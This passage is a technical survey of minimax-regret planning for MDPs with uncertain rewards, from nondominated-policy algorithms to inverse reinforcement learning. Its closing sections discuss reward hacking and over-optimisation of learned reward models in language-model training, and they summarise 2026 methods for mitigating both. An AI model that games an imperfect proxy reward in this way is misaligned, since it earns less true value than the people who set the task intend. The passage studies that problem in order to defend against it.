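The algorithm can't stop before it has found every nondominated policy. If one is missing from the list, there is a reward function for which no listed policy is optimal. A policy that isn't optimal can always be improved by changing one action. Making such a change to the best listed policy therefore gives a policy that beats the whole list under that reward function, and the search will find it.

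πWitness runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies. This doesn't contradict the 2009 hardness result, because the number of nondominated policies can grow exponentially.

The number of nondominated policies depends much more on the reward function than on the number of states. When the reward was a sum of terms for two yes-or-no features, the average rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 as the number of states rose from 4 to 64. Regan and Boutilier then kept 64 states and varied the number of features. Each feature has two unknown rewards, one for yes and one for no.

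| Unknown rewards | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time for πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Individual MDPs differed widely from these averages. With eight unknown rewards, the standard deviation of the running time was nearly as large as the average. If every state-action pair has its own unknown reward, even a very small MDP can have a huge number of nondominated policies.

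### Using only part of the list

A planner can save time by using an incomplete list of policies. Let ε be the most by which the best listed policy falls short of the optimal policy under any feasible reward function. Suppose the policy f minimises the maximum regret against listed policies, and that maximum is δ′. Then no policy can beat f by more than δ′ + ε, because no policy is more than ε better than the best listed one. The maximum regret of f is therefore at most ε above the minimax regret, which δ′ can't exceed. Regan and Boutilier's theorem gives a looser limit of 2ε.

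They tested incomplete lists on MDPs with five actions and six unknown rewards, adding policies from πWitness in an order meant to reduce the error quickly. With 256 states, the relative error in minimax regret fell below 2% after 500 policies. Finding those policies took just under two hours on average, but the planner can do this once, before questioning the user. Each regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds, fast enough to repeat after every answer.

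The timing comparisons didn't include an even simpler method for problems like these. When six unknown rewards each have a separate interval, their possible values form a box with 2⁶ = 64 corners, and a policy's regret is always largest at a corner. The planner could solve an ordinary MDP for each corner and then find the exact minimax regret with the linear program for a short list of rewards. Eight unknown rewards give 256 corners, compared with an average of 6,116 nondominated policies.

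This also explains why an incomplete list can be so accurate. In the example, the corners are x = 1 and x = 10, where Careful and Short are optimal. Leaving Middle off the list gives ε = 0.2, from the gap at x = 2, but doesn't change the minimax regret. A list of nondominated policies is most useful when the feasible set has more corners than there are nondominated policies. This can happen when many rewards are unknown but few affect which policy is best, or when the user's answers link several rewards.

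### Moving from one region to the next

Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region of the feasible reward set, and together the regions cover the set. The geometric traversal algorithm by Oh and Kim moves between these regions. It starts from any reward function, finds the optimal policy and computes the boundaries of that policy's region. These boundaries are given by linear inequalities, each of which holds when switching to a particular action in a particular state wouldn't improve the policy. For each inequality, the algorithm searches for a reward function that violates it and satisfies the others, then finds the optimal policy for that reward function.

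In the example, the algorithm starts from x = 10 and finds that Short is optimal down to x = 2.4. It crosses that boundary and finds Middle, then crosses the next boundary at x = 1.6 and finds Careful.

The work geometric traversal does for each new policy doesn't depend on how many it has already found, so its running time is only proportional to the number of nondominated policies. In πWitness, each policy found adds a constraint to every later linear program, so the programs keep growing. Oh and Kim found geometric traversal orders of magnitude faster than πWitness in their experiments, where finding the nondominated policies took much longer than computing minimax regret from them.

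That number can still be very large, so they also developed an approximate version, which draws random straight lines through the feasible reward set and collects the optimal policy from each region a line crosses. Problems with 64 states, 5 actions and a four-dimensional reward had an average of 10,697 nondominated policies. On these problems, the approximate version reduced the error in minimax regret to below 5% in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness. It reduced the error to below 1% in 33 seconds, which πWitness did not do in 20 minutes.

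However, the approximate version collected about 730 policies to reach the 5% level, while πWitness needed only 72 because it has a rule for choosing the most promising policies first. The planner has to solve a linear program for every listed policy each time it searches for the adversary's best response, so a longer list slows down every step of an interview. This delay may outweigh the time saved in building the list.

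### Changing the list during an interview

As the user answers questions, the feasible reward set shrinks, and some policies are no longer optimal for any reward in it. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) removes them to keep the list short. For example, if the user says that the short route is worth at least 5.5, the planner can remove Careful and Middle. In larger problems, removing policies makes room for others that improve the approximation for the remaining rewards.

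The method chooses new policies by checking the corners of the regions in which each listed policy is the best on the list. With Careful and Short on the list, Careful is better from x = 1 to x = 2 and Short from x = 2 to x = 10. Within each region, the shortfall from the optimal value is a convex function of the rewards, because the optimal value is convex and the listed policy's value is linear. Its maximum is therefore at a corner. The shortfall is 0 at x = 1 and x = 10 and 0.2 at x = 2, so the planner adds Middle, the optimal policy at x = 2.

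Unlike πWitness, this algorithm gives the planner the value of ε at every stage, and so an upper limit on regret. In tests with 128 states, ε fell to well under 1% of its starting value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but the difference in speed shrank as the number of unknown rewards rose.

Regan and Boutilier then tested the method on COACH, the prompting system for people with dementia. The task had 14 steps. At each point the system could wait, give one of several increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. The 12 unknown rewards covered task completion, progress, delay and prompts. Keeping each regret calculation to a second or less limited the list to less than 5% of the nondominated policies. The system had ten seconds to update the list while it waited for each answer.

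| | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions needed to cut the regret limit to 20% of its starting value | almost 35 | about 12 |
| Result of further questions | stuck at about 18% after 40 questions | optimal policy found after about 60 questions |

With a fixed list of policies, progress stalled because ε never changed. However much the user revealed about the rewards, the system couldn't rule out a better policy among those left off the list.

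In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy also separate a policy's value, which they treat as a vector, from the user's preferences, which they treat as a set of unknown weights. They reduce the problem to finding one polytope for each.

### Policies that don't randomise

The methods above generally produce randomised policies. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, is easier for people to read and check. Alizadeh, Traversi and Osmani (2021) show that computing the best randomised policy and then taking its most likely action in each state can give a result far from the best deterministic policy.

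For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can either wait or leave. Leaving ends the task and earns 90 under r1 but nothing under r2. Waiting earns nothing under r1 and 1 per step under r2, so waiting forever is worth 10 under r2.

| Policy | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave with probability 9/19 at each step | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Always wait | 90 | 0 | 90 |
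| Leave at once | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The minimax regret policy is the randomised one. At each step it is slightly more likely to wait, but it will almost certainly leave before long. Always taking the more likely action gives a policy that never leaves, with a maximum regret of 90. Leaving at once has a maximum regret of 10, so a user who wants a deterministic policy can have one with little extra regret, as long as the planner searches for it directly.

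Alizadeh and colleagues do this with branch and bound, which splits the possible solutions into groups, for instance by fixing the action in one state, and calculates a lower limit on the maximum regret within each group. If that limit is at least as high as the maximum regret of the best policy found so far, the planner can discard the group. In the worst case it still has to examine an exponential number of groups. This is expected because finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with only two possible reward functions, as a reduction from the partition problem shows.

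### Sampling when transitions also vary

All the methods that list nondominated policies assume known transition probabilities, because they need each policy to have the same visitation frequencies in every possible model.

In *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017) developed an approach they first published in 2013. They draw a finite number of complete MDPs from the possible ones and minimise the largest regret across this sample. Because each draw sets every transition and reward together, the sample can represent connections between them. For instance, if bad weather slows every road, all the roads are slow in the same draw.

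The resulting problem is difficult because the equations for a policy's value multiply the probability p of taking an action by the value v of taking it, and both are unknown. For deterministic policies, p is 0 or 1, and a mixed-integer program can represent the product exactly. For randomised policies, Ahmed and colleagues rewrite it as

pv = ((v + p)/2)² − ((v − p)/2)²

and approximate each square with straight line segments.

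A policy's maximum regret over the sample can be lower than its maximum regret over all possible MDPs, because the sample may leave out the ones where its regret is highest. If 5% of the possible MDPs are especially bad for a policy, the chance that 25 independent draws miss all of them is about 28%.

### Shortcuts that look only a little way ahead

The mixed-integer program becomes too slow on large problems, so Ahmed and colleagues also minimised quantities that are easier to compute than regret. One is cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR), the expected sum, over all steps, of the difference between the highest immediate reward available in the current state and the immediate reward of the chosen action. If the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, CEMR equals ordinary regret.

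In other cases CEMR can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 now or 10 later, but not both. Taking the 3 has a CEMR of 0 and a regret of 7, while taking the 10 has a CEMR of 3 and a regret of 0, so a planner that minimised CEMR would choose the 3. Ahmed and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two measures can differ, but in this example it allows regret to exceed CEMR by as much as 20, which is too loose to be useful.

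The other measure, one-step regret, is the regret that would remain after the best change to the policy at a single time step. The algorithm for it finds policies that are only locally optimal.

They tested the methods on managing a warehouse's stock and planning a disaster rescue. Minimising one-step regret gave the lowest maximum regret on both problems, and CEMR came second on the warehouse problem. Both did better than the program that targeted regret itself. No method can beat an exact solution, but that program was an approximation, so solving a substitute problem well could give lower maximum regret.

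### A Bellman equation for regret

CEMR goes wrong in the last example because it ignores the reward of 10 that comes later. Rigter and colleagues avoid this by adding up each action's gap, the value it loses over the whole task if the agent acts optimally afterwards. They work with costs, but in terms of rewards, and without discounting, their equation is

reg(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) (gap(s, a) + Σₜ P(t | s, a) reg(t))

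Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Taking the 3 now has a gap of 7, which is its true regret. The equation is a Bellman equation, meaning that it relates the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it.

The equation is exact for a single known MDP. For an uncertain MDP, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary choose a new MDP after each action. The planner can then work backwards through the task, which is much faster than searching over whole policies. In 2021 they claimed that this gives the exact minimax regret if the uncertainties for different state-action pairs are independent. In February 2023 they attached a corrigendum describing an error in the original paper.

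The claim as stated in 2021 fails even in a very small example. An agent can stop and earn 8, or continue to a second state, where it can take either 5 or an unknown reward x, which is 0 or 10. One possible policy is to continue and then take the 5.

| x | Best possible total | Gap for continuing | Gap for taking the 5 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

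The policy's maximum regret is 5, but an adversary that can change its choice between steps will use x = 0 for the first gap and x = 10 for the second, for a total of 8. The total is too high because the gap for continuing already depends on a reward that the agent might collect later. Dependence between unknowns can't be the cause, since there is only one unknown number. Independent parameters are therefore not enough to make the step-by-step calculation exact.

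The calculation is still useful because it gives an upper bound on a policy's true maximum regret. Giving the adversary more freedom can only raise the result, so the bound is valid, though it may be too pessimistic. Rigter and colleagues prove a limit on the overestimate for dependent uncertainties. This limit depends on how much the costs, transitions and optimal values differ between MDPs. When the transitions vary, it also includes a term that grows with the square of the expected number of steps.

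To reduce the overestimate, they make the adversary keep the same MDP for n steps at a time. In the example, n = 2 gives the correct answer of 5. The planner must then plan n steps at once, so a larger n takes more computation.

### What carries over to unknown rewards

An MDP in which only the rewards are unknown is a special case of these wider models, so all of the methods for uncertain MDPs apply to it. But there is little reason to use those methods if randomised policies are acceptable. For a short list of reward functions, one linear program gives the exact minimax regret without CEMR or a step-by-step adversary. Sampling reward functions could help when the feasible set has too many corners to list, though the guarantee would then cover only the sampled functions.

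The methods for uncertain MDPs are more useful when the policy has to be deterministic, because the linear program can't enforce determinism. The step-by-step calculation is still flawed, however, since the only unknown in the example above was a reward.

### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes people learn which MDP is the true one just before they act. A rescue team, for example, may see which roads are blocked when it arrives. The team could then follow the best plan for those conditions, but only if it had already practiced that plan, and it can't train for every situation. A hospital that must validate each treatment protocol faces a similar limit.

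Lutz and colleagues therefore ask which k deterministic policies to prepare. Once the true MDP is known, the user follows whichever prepared policy is best for it. The aim is to find the k policies for which the largest remaining regret is smallest:

min over π₁, …, πₖ of max over M of min over i of regret(M, πᵢ)

The smallest maximum regret is 1 if the user must commit to either Careful or Short before learning whether r1 or r2 is true, and 0 if the user can prepare both.

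Their NP-hardness proof covers the case of a single policy, so the general problem is NP-hard too. Their exact algorithm, KAPS, nests one branch-and-bound search inside another. The outer search divides the candidate MDPs into k groups, and the inner search finds the best shared policy for each group by requiring or forbidding specific actions in certain states.

The inner search computes a lower bound on regret by solving each MDP in the group separately under the current restrictions. If the best policy still allowed in some MDP is 90 worse than the unrestricted optimum, no shared policy under those restrictions can have a maximum regret below 90. In the example with waiting and leaving, forbidding the agent to leave gives this bound of 90 under r1. The planner has already computed a maximum regret of 10 for leaving at once, so it can discard the restriction. The algorithm finds good policies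 early by averaging the MDPs in a group and solving the average MDP. The outer search starts with the MDPs that are hardest to combine so that it can reject bad groupings quickly.

Lutz and colleagues first tested KAPS with k = 1 to compare it with earlier methods. Each method had five minutes per problem on a laptop. The table gives the maximum regret of the policies on some of the 13 test problems. "3-step adversary" is the method of Rigter and colleagues with n = 3.

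| Problem | States | MDPs | CEMR | 3-step adversary | Mixed-integer program | KAPS | Time for KAPS to prove optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 18 | 6 | 31.5 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 | under 1 second |
| Maintenance, large | 501 | 18 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 9 seconds |
| Disaster rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1 second |
| Disaster rescue, large | 100 | 20 | 3.56 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 | not proved |
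| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | not proved |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 197 seconds |

KAPS had the lowest or tied for the lowest regret on 11 of the 13 problems, and the mixed-integer program's regret was only 0.01 lower on the other two. KAPS proved its answer optimal on nine problems and the mixed-integer program on three. On the large rescue problem, the mixed-integer program did far worse than CEMR within the time limit, which fits the 2017 finding that minimizing a substitute for regret can work better than trying to minimize regret directly. But CEMR was the worst of the four methods on the smaller rescue problem and on power management, so it isn't a reliable substitute. Lutz and colleagues didn't test one-step regret, which had performed best in 2017.

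The maintenance problem is the only one of the six types in which only the rewards vary. A machine's owner knows how quickly it wears out but not what repairs and replacements will cost. On all three sizes of this problem, a much cruder method did as well as KAPS and took about a second at most. It finds the optimal policy for each candidate MDP and keeps the policy with the lowest maximum regret across all the candidates. The advantage of KAPS here was that it proved no deterministic policy does better.

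As k increased, the biggest reduction in regret always came from adding a second policy. This eliminated regret on the power management problem and the smallest frozen lake problem, and reduced it substantially on the others. Further policies helped less and less. With k = 2, KAPS solved every maintenance problem within about 100 seconds, including one with 501 states and another with 100 candidate MDPs.

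In the frozen lake problem, an agent crosses slippery ice without knowing where the holes are, and earns 1 if it reaches the goal. The best single policy on the smallest lake had a maximum regret of 1.00, which means that in at least one layout it almost never reached the goal, where another policy almost always would. When the agent had two policies and knew the layout before choosing between them, the maximum regret was zero.

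Part of this improvement may come from the ban on randomising. An agent that moved at random would sometimes reach the goal in every layout where the goal is reachable, so the best randomised policy would presumably have a lower maximum regret than the best deterministic one. Lutz and colleagues consider the ban mild because their sets of policies often achieve zero regret, but this is weak evidence that the ban is mild for a single policy.

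Preparing several policies helps only if somebody can identify the right one before the agent starts. When the rewards represent what a user wants, this means asking the user, but the questions can be much coarser than in an interview about rewards. The owner of the machine doesn't need to know the exact cost of a repair or a replacement, only which of the two prepared policies suits those costs better.

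## Rewards learned from demonstrations and human comparisons, 2019–2026

Often a planner has nobody to ask about rewards, but it has a record of an expert doing the task, or of people choosing the better of two results. It can use this data to narrow the feasible reward set, as it would use answers to questions. Many reward functions will still fit, however much data it has.

### What behaviour reveals about rewards

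Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's policy and looks for the reward functions that explain it. In the simplest version, the planner assumes that the expert's policy is optimal, so the feasible reward set contains every reward function under which it is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give an explicit description of this set. If the expert's policy reaches every state, a reward function belongs to the set exactly when it has the form

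r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₜ P(t | s, a) V(t) − c(s, a)

Here V(s) can be any number for each state. The term c(s, a) is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. V(s) is then the optimal value of state s, and c(s, a) is the value lost by taking action a once in that state and acting optimally afterwards.

The expert's behaviour does little to determine any of these numbers. If they are all zero, every reward is zero and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying them all by 20 multiplies every reward by 20 without changing what the expert would do. The V terms can't affect the expert's choices because the −γV(t) in one step cancels the discounted V(t) in the next, leaving only the value of the starting state. When the expert avoids an action, this shows that the action is no better than the one chosen, but not how much worse it is.

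An expert who makes mistakes reveals a little more. Another common assumption is that the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally, and β measures how random the expert is. If the expert takes an action a tenth as often as their most frequent action, its Q must be lower by about 2.3β. The action frequencies therefore determine c up to the unknown scale β, but they don't determine V.

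The choice among feasible reward functions doesn't matter if the learner only has to do the same task in the same environment. An optimal expert's policy is optimal under every reward function in the feasible set, so a learner who copies it has a maximum regret of zero. But when the learner faces different transition probabilities or new constraints, the V terms, which were built from the old transition probabilities, no longer cancel. Two reward functions that explain the expert's behavior equally well can then have different optimal policies.

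### The scale of each candidate

Minimax regret depends on the relative scale of the candidate reward functions, which behaviour does not determine. Suppose the candidates are r1 and r2 from the example of Careful and Short. Multiplying r2 by 20 preserves every preference it represents but changes which policy minimax regret selects.

| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under 20 × r2 | Regret under r1 | Regret under 20 × r2 | Maximum regret |
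|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 40 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Short | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Among unmixed policies, the choice changes from Short to Careful for any multiplier above 8. Randomising makes the change smaller, but the probability of Short still falls from 8/9 to 2/7.

Standard-gamble interviews avoid the problem because every answer refers to the same best and worst outcomes. Demonstrations contain no such reference points. The planner could rescale each candidate reward function so that its worst policy is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, which would give Careful and Short the same maximum regret of 1. But this makes the strong assumption, without evidence, that the difference of 8 under r1 is as serious as the difference of 1 under r2. The scaling could also change whenever a new policy became available.

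Comparisons between pairs of results do give rewards a scale, but it measures how consistently people prefer one result, not how much the difference matters. In the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to learn rewards from such comparisons, the probability that a person prefers the first result is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first reward minus the second. A difference of 1 means that about 73% of choices favour the better result, and a difference of 4.6 means that 99% do. If 99% of people preferred an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 73% preferred an answer without dangerous medical advice because the others missed the danger, the learned rewards would make the spelling mistake look more than four times as bad.

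### When worst-case regret has no limit

If the feasible reward set has no bounds, rewards can be multiplied without limit, so every policy can have infinite maximum regret. Minimax regret then ranks all policies equally. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a small example, which also works with two rooms and two actions.

Suppose an agent in the first room can wait or push the door. The door is locked in the original environment, so both actions leave the agent where it is, and the expert always waits. In the new environment, pushing the door moves the agent to the second room for good. The discount factor is 0.9, and k is any positive number. Two of the reward functions that explain the expert are:

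- The agent earns k per step in the second room and nothing in the first. The expert couldn't reach the second room, so waiting was as good as anything else.
- The agent earns k for each step it waits in the first room and nothing otherwise.

In the new environment, always waiting has a regret of 9k under the first reward function. Pushing at once has a regret of 10k under the second, and a policy that sometimes pushes also has a regret of some multiple of k. Since k can be as large as we like, no policy has a finite maximum regret.

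In an earlier 2025 paper, Lazzati and Metelli had themselves proposed minimising the largest regret, with every reward restricted to the range from −1 to 1. In the two-room example, waiting then has a maximum regret of 18 and pushing at once has 20, so waiting is the better unmixed policy. If the range for the second room is 0 to 2 instead, the maximum regrets are 27 and 11, and pushing at once is better. The demonstrations are compatible with both ranges, so the choice of policy depends on which range the designer picks. Lazzati and Metelli now object that nobody knows what bias such a restriction introduces. They add that the worst-case policy can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute.

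Their alternative is to maximise average value over the feasible rewards, which means solving one MDP with the average reward function, which they call the reward centroid. An average over an unbounded set doesn't exist either, so this approach also requires a bounded set and weights for its members.

Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. Suppose an agent with a discount factor close to 1 can stay in one state or move permanently to a second, where it has two actions. Staying is best only if its reward is higher than both rewards in the second state, which has a probability of 1/3. Two of the four deterministic policies stay, and they differ only in what they would do in the second state. Each of these is optimal with probability 1/6, while each of the two policies that move is optimal with probability 1/3. Using these weights therefore amounts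 to assuming, before seeing any behaviour, that the expert is more likely to move.

Lazzati and Metelli bound the optimal values and how much worse the other actions are, instead of the rewards, and choose the bounds so that every deterministic policy is optimal on an equal share of the set. In states the expert visited, the centroid then assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action. In other states, it assigns every action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. For an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, one model gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. Another model divides that probability by the highest action probability in the state, then takes the logarithm.

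In the two-room example, waiting has a reward of 1, pushing has 0, and both actions in the second room have 1/2. In the new environment, always waiting is worth 10 and pushing at once is worth 4.5, so the agent waits. If the expert's policy visits 10 states, and each has at least a 10% chance of appearing in any given demonstration, 53 demonstrations are enough for the planner to find the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

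The centroid's simplicity also shows how little it captures about the expert's purpose. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where the arrow controls were reversed in the new environment. The resulting policy mostly repeated the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. If the expert had pressed the right arrow to reach something on the right, pressing it again would now move the agent away. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge earlier findings that the logarithmic reward could lead to errors in new environments. Without more information about the expert's goal, repeating the expert's actions may be a sensible default, but it has no guaranteed limit on the loss, unlike a policy with a known maximum regret.

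### Comparing with the demonstrator

An older approach to imitation uses worst cases without comparing against the best policy. In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire described imitation as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward function. The learner tries to beat the demonstrator by as much as possible:

max over f in F of min over r in 𝓡 of (r·f − r·f_D)

Here f_D is the vector of the demonstrator's visitation frequencies. The learner can always copy the demonstrator and get an objective value of 0, so the solution is at least as good as the demonstrator under every reward function in the set. Because the comparison policy is fixed, the planner does not have to search for a rival policy that depends on the reward. For a polytope of rewards, the planner can solve the problem as one linear program, as it can for maximin.

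The learner's choice depends on which policy the demonstrator follows. Suppose that r1 and r2 are both possible. If the demonstrator follows Careful, the learner copies it, because Short is worse by 1 under r2, even though it is better by 8 under r1. The learner also copies the demonstrator who follows Short. The minimax regret policy follows Short with probability 8/9 in both cases, because regret compares the learner with the best policy under each reward function, not with the demonstrator.

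The game is most useful when the demonstrator is poor. If the demonstrator's policy is worth 1 under r1 and 0 under r2, the learner chooses Short with probability 1/9 and Careful otherwise, and beats the demonstrator by 1.89 under both reward functions. This mixture is far from the minimax regret policy, and it falls 7.1 short of the best policy if r1 is the true reward. A user who wants to be sure of doing no worse than current practice has good reason to accept this shortfall, but one who suspects that current practice is far from optimal would probably prefer minimax regret.

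### Robust regret for a learned reward model

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is imperfect, too much training against it can make the responses worse. In a controlled 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, the reward model's score kept rising during training, while a stronger reward model's score rose and then fell.

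Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to this problem. They consider all the distributions of users' rewards within a certain distance of the learned reward model. A policy's expected value depends only on the average reward, so this reduces to a set of ordinary reward functions. If a prompt has n possible responses with learned scores r̂₁ to r̂ₙ, the feasible reward set contains every list of scores s₁ to sₙ for which

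|s₁ − r̂₁| + … + |sₙ − r̂ₙ| ≤ B

The budget B is the total error the adversary can introduce for that prompt. The policy gives response i probability πᵢ, and its regret is the score of the best response minus the policy's expected score.

In the theory, the policy can have a separate set of probabilities for every prompt, and the adversary has a separate budget for each one, so the problem splits into independent problems, one per prompt. A real language model is less flexible, because the same parameters shape its responses to all prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the solution for each prompt as a target that training can only approximate. A reward model's errors are probably linked across prompts too. If it overrates long answers, for example, it is likely to do so on almost every prompt, but the feasible set does not account for such connections.

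For a given policy, the adversary's best plan is to pick one response and add the whole budget to its score. If it picks response i, that response's score becomes r̂ᵢ + B, and the policy's expected score rises by Bπᵢ. The adversary picks the response whose new score exceeds the policy's new expected score by the most, so the maximum regret is

B + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − Bπᵢ) − Σᵢ πᵢr̂ᵢ

Worst-case regret is largest against a response with a high score and a low probability, so the minimax-regret policy gives some probability to close competitors of the highest-scoring response. A search down the ordered scores finds a threshold t. Each response scoring above t has probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/B, except the highest-scoring one, which receives the rest. A larger budget B lowers the threshold, so more responses receive probability.

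Maximin over the same set leads to different policies. Its adversary subtracts the whole budget B from the response the policy is most likely to give, so the maximin policy maximises its expected learned score minus B times its largest probability. The table compares the two rules for three responses with learned scores of 3, 2 and 0.

| Budget | Minimax regret probabilities | Maximin probabilities |
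|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | a tie between 1, 0, 0 and ½, ½, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.17 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

With a budget of 1, the adversary can at most make the second response as good as the first, so always giving the first has no regret. With a budget of 2, always giving the first has a maximum regret of 1, and the mixture reduces this to 0.75. As the budget grows, both rules spread their probability more widely, but minimax regret still gives more probability to responses with higher scores.

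Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the minimax regret policy has a true expected reward at least as high as the maximin policy's. This is limited support for minimax regret, because always giving the top response is better than either rule when the ranking is correct. The theorem doesn't cover incorrect rankings, which is when robustness is useful. For example, if the budget is 2 and the first response in the table has a true reward of 1, which is within the feasible set, the maximin policy has an expected reward of 1.5 and the minimax regret policy has 1.25.

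### Why the calculation is easy for a single response

This closed-form solution is consistent with Xu and Mannor's hardness result because choosing a response is a one-step decision. The adversary's rival policy is a single response, so there are at most n nondominated policies per prompt, whereas a full MDP can have exponentially many.

A language model writes a response word by word, but nothing unexpected happens between words and the reward model scores only the finished text, so treating the whole response as a single action loses nothing. This fails when the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because it must then react to results and replies it can't predict. The split into separate prompts, the closed-form solution and the theorem on correct rankings all depend on the one-step setting.

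Two other parts of Wang and colleagues' paper can be applied to MDPs. The first, replacing a distribution of rewards with its average, works in any MDP. The second bounds true regret using how heavily a policy relies on responses that are rare in the reward model's training data, and it can use visitation frequencies instead of response probabilities. The maximin bound depends on the policy's own reliance on such responses, while the minimax regret bound depends on the difference between two policies, so any reliance they share can cancel. This can make the bound tighter, but a policy with a tighter bound doesn't necessarily have lower actual regret.

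### The experiments on a small language model

No computer can list all the possible responses to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues approximated the theory. Their method builds on GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the learned score of high-scoring responses that the model rarely gives, so that the model keeps giving promising alternatives instead of settling on one response.

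The final version makes two further changes. The "soft" version shares the bonus among several sampled responses, while the "hard" version gives it all to one. The "dynamic" version also increases the budget as the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is probably less reliable for unfamiliar responses. Any complete response has a tiny probability, so the method divides each probability by the total for the sampled group and rescales the budget to match. This makes training practical, but the result loses the exact solution's guarantee.

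They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with one reward model and evaluated it with a larger reward model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the highest average improvement over the initial model, as measured by the evaluator, and the training reward model's score at the same point. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Evaluator's score at its peak | Training reward model's score at that point |
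|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, soft and dynamic | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, a standard training algorithm | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Minimax regret, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Several reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Maximin | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Three other methods intended to limit over-optimisation scored between 0.87 and 0.96. Minimax regret clearly beat maximin with the same information about the budget. It is less clear that regret itself explains the advantage over ordinary training, because the hard version did slightly worse than both GRPO and PPO. The improvement therefore depended on sharing the bonus and adjusting the budget.

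The evaluator was another reward model, and no human judges checked the results. Wang and colleagues never trained the language model on the evaluator's scores, but they used a stronger reward model to estimate the initial budget and tune other settings, so a developer without a trustworthy evaluator might do worse. The results are promising for a small model, but the advantage of 0.16 over GRPO may not carry over to larger models or to human preferences.

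### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study imperfect rewards in full MDPs, but optimise worst-case value rather than regret. The agent has an imperfect proxy for the true reward and a reference policy that behaves acceptably. The feasible reward set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is ρ over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits. This builds on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

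Every reward function in the set also has the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The fixed standard deviation puts the reward functions on a common scale. Because the mean is fixed, maximising the worst-case value is the same as maximising the worst-case improvement over the reference policy. The method is therefore closer to Syed and Schapire's comparison with a demonstrator than to ordinary maximin.

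With the mean set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, a policy's worst-case value is

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled in the same way, and χ² measures how far the policy's visitation frequencies are from those of the reference policy. The formula follows from splitting each possible reward function into a part that matches the proxy and an unrelated part. The policy gains ρm from the first part, and the adversary can choose the second to penalise whatever else the policy has changed.

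For example, suppose one state has four actions with rescaled proxy rewards of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the reference policy takes them equally often. Always taking the first action has a worst-case value of 0.73 if ρ is 0.9, but −0.47 if ρ is 0.4, which is worse than the reference policy. Taking the actions with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0 is safer. This policy changes each probability in proportion to the proxy reward, so the part of the true reward unrelated to the proxy has no effect. When ρ is 0.4, the policy improves on the reference by 0.30 under every feasible reward.

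Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, an earlier algorithm by Laidlaw and colleagues that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The table gives the average true reward in the five test environments.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic response | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
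| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
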